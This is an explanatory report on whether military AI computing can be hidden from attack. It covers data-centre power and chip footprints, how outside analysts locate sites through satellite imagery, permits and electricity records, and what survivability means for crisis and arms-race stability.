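# Can military AI be hidden from attack? Concealed computing and strategic stability

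## What military AI runs on and what strategic stability means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer weapons and do office work. Some of it runs on the weapon itself. A drone's image recogniser, for example, runs on a chip inside the drone, so an enemy has to shoot down the drone to destroy it. Large general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, need racks of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and cooling, so they run in data centres. An adversary can find and attack these buildings, so a state may try to hide them. Judging whether it can, and whether hiding them would make war between great powers more or less likely, requires both engineering and ideas that strategists developed for nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

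### Chips, models and data centres

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It does this very quickly and runs hot. In a 2026 analysis for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars write that a rack of AI chips can need over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors.

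Training is the computation that produces a model. A program repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, measures its errors and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce those errors. This usually takes weeks or months on many tightly linked chips. The final weights are the finished model, and anyone with access to them can copy them like any other file. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. It also needs accelerators, so a copy of the weights is of little use to someone without the chips to run it.

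Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are less than about 10 km apart, share an owner or operator, and contain hardware specialised for AI. The same site may run experiments, training and inference. Sites use different chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single H100 chip.

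Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, its capital cost at $35.8 billion and its IT power at 946 megawatts. IT power is the electricity for the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In November, that ranking placed Colossus 2 second by IT power, behind a site at New Carlisle with 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a margin much larger than the gap between the two sites.

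The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Few sites come near that record. Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents. These are commercial sites, and a military capability may need only a small fraction of the capacity of one.

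### What armed forces use large models for

More is publicly known about military AI in the United States than in any other country. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff military versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the platform has 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. It is suited mostly to routine, unclassified work in personnel, logistics and contracting.

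In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the leader of a Pentagon team working with the 101st Airborne Division says the team built an agent, a model that carries out a chain of steps by itself, that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. But Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who says that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home on a private subscription. For now, an attack that disabled these tools would mostly slow paperwork.

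The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 2026, lists eight companies that will put their AI on the department's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are labeled Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 holds information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department describes the purposes only in broad terms, such as better "situational understanding" and help with decisions.

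The BBC described military uses of AI in an October 2026 report, which also ran on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Analysts use the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, to organise satellite images and drone footage. They fed this material to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to other large language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. The BBC's sources, several of them anonymous, said that US forces used Claude in operations against Iran.

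The same report shows how dependent a military can become on one supplier. After Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline on 27 February for phasing out its products. The Pentagon did not say it had stopped using them until October. Emil Michael, its technology chief, called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, and told Vincent and other reporters in September that Maven had moved to other models months before. But the BBC's sources said Claude was still in use for intelligence work and operations a week before the October announcement. On either account, changing models completely took months even with every data centre intact, though a contract dispute is a poor test of how fast a military would move in an emergency.

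The machines also come largely from commercial companies. The Pentagon buys cloud computing, the use of someone else's computers over a network, through a $9 billion contract arrangement that has so far been limited to four large providers. It now wants to admit more firms, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026). Oracle (2026) says its own agreement is to deploy AI on the Pentagon's "classified cloud networks".

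Commercially owned data centres can be on military bases. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army invited private developers to build power plants on nine of its bases, with the option of adding data centres, preferably ones that can support classified work. The department's May announcement named companies and networks but no buildings, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much of the classified AI runs on the providers' own premises and how much on military sites.

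### Existence, location and quality

"Secret military AI" can mean that outsiders do not know a capability exists, that they do not know where it is, or that they do not know how good it is. A state can keep any one of these secret while revealing the others, and arguments about hidden AI go wrong when people confuse them.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before others described it in the open literature. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and suggests that AI could lead to more such secrets, because advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see.

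With the Pentagon's classified AI the existence is public, down to the list of suppliers, and the location is not.

The existence and location of Colossus 2 are both known, and Epoch AI has estimated how many chips it has, but a photograph of the roof does not show which models run inside or how well they perform. Epoch AI cautions that a large site can run many jobs at once for different users, and Colossus 2 serves three companies. Even an owner may misjudge how good a model is, because that depends partly on how many chips the owner gives it. Models can now use extra computing on a problem before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks out of reach at low effort become possible with enough computing.

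These secrets have different effects in a war. An attacker must know where a facility is to hit it with a missile, so uncertainty about the facility's quality doesn't protect it once its location is known. That uncertainty might even provoke an attack if the adversary overestimates the quality. Keeping a facility's existence secret protects it as long as nobody thinks to look for it, but a capability that nobody has heard of cannot deter anyone. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to determine when revealing a clandestine capability would calm a rival and when a government should avoid revealing it.

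### Survivability and the two kinds of stability

Survivability is the share of a capability that still works after an attack. If ten equal sites share a job and an attacker destroys three, survivability is 70%, provided that the other seven can carry on without them. There are three routes to a higher figure:

- Concealment keeps an adversary from knowing that a facility exists, where it is, or what it does.
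- Hardening makes a facility withstand attack once the adversary has found it, for instance by putting it underground.
- Dispersal spreads the capability over many sites, so that no small number of strikes removes it.

Large AI data centres start out weak on all of these. They are big, fixed and costly, as Vogt and Kollars note in their piece for the Modern War Institute, and they depend on local power, water and data lines that an attacker can also hit. Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

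The effect of survivability on governments' behaviour is clearest with nuclear weapons. Counterforce is attack on an adversary's military means, above all its nuclear forces, to stop their use. Suppose two rivals each keep 100 missiles in silos at known places, each missile carries two warheads, and one warhead reliably destroys one silo. The side that fires first can use 50 missiles to destroy all 100 on the other side and have 50 left. A side that waits risks losing all its missiles, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first, even if neither wants war. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first when war seems near. If both sides instead kept their missiles where the other could not find them, a first strike would accomplish nothing and both governments could wait.

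Arms-race stability concerns peacetime. It holds when neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons, because neither would gain much by doing so or have much to fear if the other did. The silos also fail this test, since a government that feels vulnerable will dig more of them and its rival will add warheads to target the new ones. But a weapon can strengthen one kind of stability while weakening the other. Hidden missiles remove the reward for striking first, but a rival that cannot count them may build enough weapons to prepare for the worst case.

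The missile submarine is the standard example of a hidden force that avoids most of this trouble. Governments announce how many boats they intend to have, but hide where each one is on patrol. The United States, for example, plans twelve of its new Columbia class. A rival can count the fleet and knows that an attack would bring retaliation, but can't prevent it because it doesn't know where to find the boats on patrol. Three NATO countries and Russia rely in large part on these submarines for nuclear deterrence, according to Pruet and colleagues.

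A data centre only partly fits the pattern. Unlike a submarine, it cannot move away once an adversary has found it. Most data centres also draw on the local grid, while a missile submarine carries its own reactor. Even submarines stay hidden only as long as sensors are poor. As an illustration, not a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The following decade would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate, before the last Columbia-class submarine had made its first deployment.

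In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019) calls an action strategic if it is consequential enough to shift the balance of power. Davis argues that AI able to locate and track mobile missiles or other strategic forces could upset deterrence by making a disarming counterforce strike look possible. Even the belief that a rival had such a system might be enough to upset deterrence. If so, the side whose missiles are at risk has a reason to want the computers running the system destroyed, and their owner has a reason to hide them.

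An analyst who wants to know whether a particular military AI can be hidden, and whether it should be, has to answer several questions in order. The first is which parts must survive and how large they are, because hiding a few racks is very different from hiding a gigawatt campus. The next are how outsiders find AI data centres and how far concealment can go at each size. The analyst can then use evidence from the 2026 attacks on such buildings to estimate how much a larger attack would disable, and for how long, and what protection can do for facilities too big to hide. These estimates are needed before asking how hidden AI changes the incentive to strike first in a crisis. The last topics are inspection and deterrence by sabotage, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI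 projects.

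## Working out which parts must survive and how large they are

A defence ministry that wants "its AI" to survive an attack could mean any of four things. It may only want to keep the weights, so that it can run the model again later. It may want a few running copies, enough for a headquarters and its intelligence staff. It may want to keep serving hundreds of thousands of people and automated agents, which takes a large fleet of servers. Or it may want to keep training new models. The weights fit on a pocket-sized disk, while the largest AI data centres draw more electricity than San Diego. Until the ministry has chosen among these, nobody can say whether its AI could stay hidden.

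### One copy of a model

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) per weight, takes up one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Each of the eight cache drives in a current Nvidia server holds 3.84 TB, so a single drive could store three copies of the model.

Running the model takes more equipment, because the accelerators have to hold the weights in their own fast memory. Nvidia lists 2.3 TB of this memory for its DGX B300, a server with eight accelerators. One server can therefore hold the trillion-weight model, with 1.3 TB left for the text its users are working on. It weighs 168 kg, stands 44 cm high and draws 14.5 kilowatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) equates 6 megawatts with about 5,500 American homes, so the server draws about as much power as 13 homes.

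Nvidia's older DGX H100 server has eight H100 chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so the same model would need two of these servers. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a real trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits. According to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a setup guide for a widely used program that runs models, the smallest workable unit for long inputs is 16 chips of the H100's generation, enough to fill two DGX H100 servers. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but stores many of them at about 4 bits and the rest at 16, for a total of about 1.56 TB. vLLM's *Kimi K3* puts the minimum at eight Nvidia GB300 accelerators, with several servers for heavy use.

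Model weights are easy to protect from bombs because they can be copied. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 to the public on 27 July 2026, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), and no attack could now destroy every copy. The owner of a secret model can keep disks in several safes, although each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the weights. Some protections against theft also make the weights easier to lose. Scher and Thiergart discuss encrypting weights so that only certain chips, each with its own secret key, can read them. This would stop a thief from using a stolen file, but it would also lock out the owner if an attack destroyed those chips and no other copy of the keys existed.

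### Ten thousand copies

A server can answer many requests at once, but beyond some limit users have to wait. There is no public estimate of how many copies of an AI model an armed force would need in a war. Suppose it wants 10,000 DGX B300 servers, each running one copy. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has 1.7 million users, so that would be one server for every 170 users. This might be more than enough for people who occasionally ask about travel rules, but far too little for agents that work through intelligence reports all day.

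The servers alone would draw 145 megawatts. To get from there to the power of a whole site, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses two formulas:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- Total site power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

The 1.14 multiplier covers network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers. The second multiplier covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. The example fleet needs 165 megawatts of IT power, or 200 to 230 megawatts for the whole site. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the fleet would cost about $6.3 billion.

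If the ministry runs ten thousand copies instead of one, it needs ten thousand times as much electricity, but the secret file stays the same size. Ten copies would need about 200 kilowatts, including cooling. Ten may be enough for a command staff if a few people use the model for a few important jobs.

### Reading the published figures

Two of the most useful rules of thumb for converting chip counts to power seem to disagree. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each.

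The two figures differ only because of rounding. Both are based on Nvidia's maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. For 10,000 chips, that is 12.75 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten round to 10 because they work in powers of ten (100 kilowatts for 100 chips, 1 megawatt for 1,000). For 100,000 chips, it is 127.5 megawatts, which Scher and Thiergart round up.

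Neither figure includes the rest of the building. With Epoch AI's multipliers, 10,000 H100s need 14.5 megawatts of IT power and between 17 and 20 megawatts in total. The chips alone need only 7 megawatts, based on SemiAnalysis's figure of 700 watts per H100. The same hall of machines can therefore be correctly described as needing 7, 10, 13, 14.5 or 20 megawatts. For sites with Nvidia's later GB200 systems, Epoch AI calculates that total power at full load is 2.44 times what the accelerators alone draw.

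### Why worse chips take up more room

The H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, and different chips need very different amounts of electricity to supply it. Nvidia rates the H100 server at 32 petaFLOPS (32 quadrillion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic and the B300 server at 72. Assuming that Nvidia counts operations the same way for both, the B300 server has the computing capacity of 18 H100 chips.

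To supply 100,000 H100-equivalents, an operator would need 12,500 of the older servers, with 145 megawatts of IT power, or about 5,600 of the newer ones, which each draw more power but need only 92 megawatts in total. Scher and Thiergart cite computing per watt as improving by about 1.6 times a year. The newer server came out about three years after the older one, yet it provides only about 1.6 times as much computing per watt, at least in 8-bit arithmetic. An analyst therefore shouldn't count on the footprint shrinking as fast as the cited rate implies.

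Chinese operators have trouble getting Nvidia's best chips, so they need more power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend 910B and 910C chips, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.86 at Colossus 2. At Horinger's rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 210 megawatts.

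All that electricity turns into heat, so the operator also needs more cooling equipment and floor space, which outsiders look for. Huawei needed three buildings to reach Horinger's present capacity. The first opened with 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the other two had opened by August 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts in early 2028. The last building in that projection would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and draw 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is less efficient than the site's average today. It would use the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI estimates has roughly half the performance of an H100.

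These ratios depend on Epoch AI identifying the chips correctly. It can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but it then has to work out which chips are inside. An analyst who saw 170 megawatts at Horinger and wrongly assumed B300 servers would credit Huawei with about 185,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. That would be a serious error for a government deciding how worried to be about a rival.

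### A training programme

Training a leading model takes more chips than most other uses, and those chips have to exchange results constantly. One example is the first Colossus site in Memphis, which its owner, then called xAI, built for training. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* describes the site as 200,000 accelerators in a single interconnected cluster. If all of them were H100s, the formula above would give 291 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI lists the site at 280 megawatts, which is close enough to give some confidence in the method.

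The table puts the ministry's four choices side by side, using Nvidia's server ratings and Epoch AI's multipliers.

| What must survive | Equipment | IT power | Total site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | One disk | None while in storage | None while in storage |
| One running copy | 1 B300 server | 17 kW | 20–23 kW |
| Ten running copies | 10 B300 servers | 165 kW | 200–230 kW |
| A large fleet | 10,000 B300 servers | 165 MW | 200–230 MW |
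| A training cluster of early 2025 | 200,000 H100s | 291 MW | 350–410 MW |

The leading sites have grown much larger since. Besides New Carlisle and Colossus 2, Epoch AI put OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. Other published figures are much lower. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, who put New Carlisle at 751 megawatts and Abilene at 295. Companies open these sites in stages, so estimates made months apart can differ widely, and an analyst needs to know the date of each one.

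How large a training cluster the ministry needs depends on what it wants to train. Pre-training, which builds a model from scratch, usually needs the most computing. Post-training, which adjusts a finished model for particular tasks, usually needs far less, so a state that had lost its largest cluster but kept its models' weights could still adapt them. According to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart, training also becomes about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A ministry content with today's level of ability could therefore use fewer chips each year, but one that wants to keep up with its rivals can't, because they benefit from the same improvements and keep adding chips.

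The cluster also doesn't have to be in one place. Google trained an early version of its Gemini model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000, with each site drawing about 6 megawatts, and think a government would accept it even if it cost 30% more. The 30% figure is illustrative. Their evidence was Google's experience on its own fast network and much smaller academic experiments, and neither shows what such a run would cost a government that also had to keep it secret.

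### Models on weapons, and users at a distance

Some military AI runs outside these buildings. Scher and Thiergart point out that small models already run on a personal laptop. A model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the example above, and a vehicle or a large drone can carry a chip that runs it. These models would keep working even if an enemy destroyed every data centre in the country. But they would stop getting updates, so they would slowly become less useful as the enemy changed its equipment and camouflage.

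A ship or a command post could house a larger computer. One B300 server is small enough, but Nvidia designed it for data centres, and it needs 14.5 kilowatts of power and incoming air between 10 and 30 °C. The unit would have to bring a generator and an air-conditioned shelter.

Everyone else reaches the large models over a network, so a surviving server is useless to them if their connection to it is cut. A copy of a model in a bunker with no outside connection can serve only the people inside. If 80% of a force's servers survive an attack but only half of those can still reach their users, the force can use only 40% of its original servers.

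How fast the connection must be depends on what it carries. A page of text is a few thousand bytes, so even a slow connection can carry questions and answers. Training across several sites needs vastly more capacity. Scher and Thiergart use this difference in a proposal for inspectors, in which a group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but an outside connection that could carry text answers and would be too slow for the constant updates of a training run. But military users often want the model to analyze satellite images and drone video, which are far larger than text. The force then needs a faster connection, or a small model near the camera to pick out the few images worth sending.

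The weights can also be sent over a network. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a very good connection (10 gigabits a second) and 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. A ministry that expected to lose its main sites would do better to store copies next to the spare servers beforehand than to rely on sending them during a war.

### Two common mistakes

A military AI capability depends on surviving servers as well as surviving weights. Suppose an attack destroys 9,500 of the owner's 10,000 servers but none of the backup disks. The model is intact, but only 500 copies can run. If preparing briefs for commanders takes 50 servers, that work can continue as before. If sorting all incoming drone footage takes 8,000, the force can sort only about 6% of it, even if it gives up everything else. Survivability is therefore a different number for each job, and an analyst who reports a single figure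 for "the AI" hides the owner's choice about which jobs to keep running. The owner could also use less computing for each question and accept worse answers. Replacing the lost servers would take time, and in a short war it might not happen at all.

The opposite mistake is to treat the loss of training capacity as the loss of AI already in use. If an attack destroyed the training cluster but left the fleet alone, the AI that soldiers use would keep working as before. The force would lose its next model, which matters in a long rivalry but very little in a war of a few weeks. An attacker who wants to stop AI-assisted targeting this month therefore gains nothing by hitting a site used only for training.

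Few sites are used only for training, and the owner can switch the chips between training and inference. At 16 H100s per copy, the first Colossus cluster could run 12,500 copies of the trillion-weight model, more than the whole fleet in the example. Destroying it would also remove the best available replacement for inference servers lost elsewhere.

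## How an AI data centre is found from outside

The biggest sites in the last section draw as much electricity as a city and are hard to miss once someone knows roughly where to look. Most public knowledge of where AI runs comes from small teams with no access to secret information. They pick up a lead from a news story, a permit or a company's announcement, look for the building in satellite images, and estimate its capacity from the equipment outside. Intelligence services have other methods too, but outsiders can check only the searches that rely on public information.

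### From a lead to a building

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news outlets, other people's databases, social media posts and its own earlier list of computing clusters. The team learned of a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. It knew only the county, so it searched images of much of the area until it found freshly cleared land with new buildings that matched an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. The team finds some sites by accident, as when it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre in a business park in Ohio.

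The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images with pixels 10 metres across, which is enough to see land clearing and large roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A recent commercial image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A small institute therefore can't photograph a whole country this way and has to know where to look first.

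Public documents often give a data centre's address. American data centres normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators cause pollution, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. The application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. But the rules on publishing permits vary between local governments and even more between countries, and some sites have no documents online.

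From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three signs:

- External cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row along the side of the building.
- A substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it is usually an open yard of electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

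The Federation of American Scientists points out that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. It also warns that the signs that identify a data centre vary between companies and countries, and that a substation next to one may serve other customers.

Cooling is often the most useful of the three. Huawei's site at Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) noticed that one zone had far fewer cooling towers than the other two. They concluded that this zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, because AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space and so need more cooling. They left the zone out of their estimate.

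Satellite images are more useful for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identifies the site as a data centre. Once the announcement had given the location, images could be used to check the company's claims. They were consistent with its claim to have broken ground by October 2024. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only around August, although Khazna may have meant something else by its statement.

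The study is by someone who had worked on Epoch AI's project, so its favourable view of the method isn't independent. Still, the distinction between following a data centre and finding one makes sense. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to complete, and the site changes from month to month during construction. Images may show the layout of the halls before the roof goes on. A finished building changes very little, and it may look too generic from outside for anyone to identify it without a lead.

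### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team wants to know a site's power first, because computing capacity and cost follow from it, and that cooling is a good clue to power. Epoch AI uses this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

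A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates a unit's capacity from its type of cooling, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Cooling capacity is divided by the overhead to estimate IT power because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity lies somewhere between the IT power and the power of the whole site. For a Google site, where Epoch AI by default takes total power to be 1.2 times IT power, the overhead should be between 1 and 1.2.

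One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From an image of these, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute equals one "cooling tower ton", and each ton removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies a capacity of 211.7 megawatts (144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts), which is within 1% of the estimate from the image.

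This confirms the estimate of cooling capacity but not of IT power. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by an overhead of at most 1.2 gives at least 175 megawatts of IT power for the building. Yet Epoch AI's directory entry, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts for each of the site's three operating buildings. Operators often install spare cooling in case some fails, which could explain part of the gap. An analyst with only the image and the formula would estimate more than twice the IT power that Epoch AI lists.

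Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it could compare the model's estimate with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the team had used the same reference data to adjust the model after larger initial errors, so the model will probably be somewhat less accurate on new sites. Epoch AI's broader margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in four cases out of five, is safer to use.

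The model also depends on someone identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated a power use of 1.5 gigawatts. It noticed the mistake because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power, but a 30% error would have been much harder to spot.

The model does not work for some buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. One example is Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. It is an ordinary commercial building that nobody was trying to hide. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get hotter.

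The best protection against such errors is several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of the power per building, some based on reported power figures and others on the cooling or the chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the team settled on 147.

The last step, converting megawatts to computing capacity, adds more uncertainty. If the owner hasn't disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the company was buying a few months before the building opened. Cottier and Bye assume a four-month lag between sale and use at Horinger. They estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

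### Searching by machine

To find every AI data centre in a rival's territory, including unannounced ones, a government could use a program to examine satellite images of every large building there. Joshua Clymer built a classifier of this kind in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found all the data centres in its sample with more than 10 megawatts of power capacity, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

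Data centres become harder to hide somewhere near 10 megawatts because of their cooling equipment. A facility of that size fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Such equipment is economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller data centres use the same air-cooled units as hospitals and supermarkets.

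Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many data centres were in the sample, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret. If the sample had only five sites above that size, a classifier that finds 55% of such sites on average would still find all five about one time in twenty. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the threshold rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might find smaller sites.

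They give no false-alarm rate either. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings and 100 of them are AI data centres. A classifier that finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings will flag about 1,100 in total, and only one in eleven of those will be an AI data centre. Analysts could check 1,100 buildings by hand, but if the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the other buildings, they will have more than 10,000 to check.

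Other automated searches have done less well. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tests how well general-purpose models for satellite data recognise different kinds of infrastructure. On data centres, seven models had F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.51. A perfect model would score 1, and one that found half the data centres and was right in half its alarms would score 0.5. A baseline that used random features scored 0.29, so some of the models had learned very little about what a data centre looks like. These results don't contradict Clymer's, because a general-purpose model has a harder task than a program built to find one kind of building.

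People still do much of the checking. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), researchers compared each candidate site with detailed aerial and satellite images, looking at the building's shape, the campus layout and the electrical equipment nearby. They threw out the sites that didn't fit and ended up with 403 very large data centres in the contiguous United States. Because people can check candidates this way, a program that narrows millions of buildings to a few thousand is useful even if it is often wrong.

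### Heat, electricity, trade records and people

Thermal images can show whether the cooling units visible in ordinary photographs are working. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that the company's thermal images, with 3.5-metre pixels, are fine enough to show which chillers and substation units are active, and can reveal a site's start-up days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu has released an image of an American data centre in which some parts are warm and others dormant. The company sells these images and gives no error rates for its claims, but the Federation of American Scientists also names thermal imaging as a promising next step, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site opened.

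Ordinary satellite images occasionally also show whether a data centre is running. In one image of Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves between the satellite's recordings of different colours. Both signs suggested that the buildings were running.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks like any other building. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so a constant load narrows the search but is not enough to identify a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 megawatts. The records belong to the electricity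 company. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that a rival government would have to obtain them by espionage or take its own measurements of the grid.

Investigators can trace AI chips through customs and financial records. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a surge in chip imports to a region, far beyond what the known data centres there could need. Banks could also flag unusually large chip purchases. Such evidence usually points to a company or a region rather than a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Ownership data doesn't show where the chips are,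 but it helps investigators decide whom to watch.

Employees, contractors and neighbours are the other source, since they can know about a site that no satellite has picked out. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying people who report one. They point to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Neighbours may also have their own reasons to look closely. According to the Federation of American Scientists, photographs from a specially commissioned flight over the first Colossus site in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI's permits covered only 15. Residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines.

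Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or stray electromagnetic signals have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than to search for one. They might be most useful for an underground site, which a camera can't see. It is harder to judge how well any of these methods works against a state that is deliberately hiding a site.

### Locating a site and knowing its use

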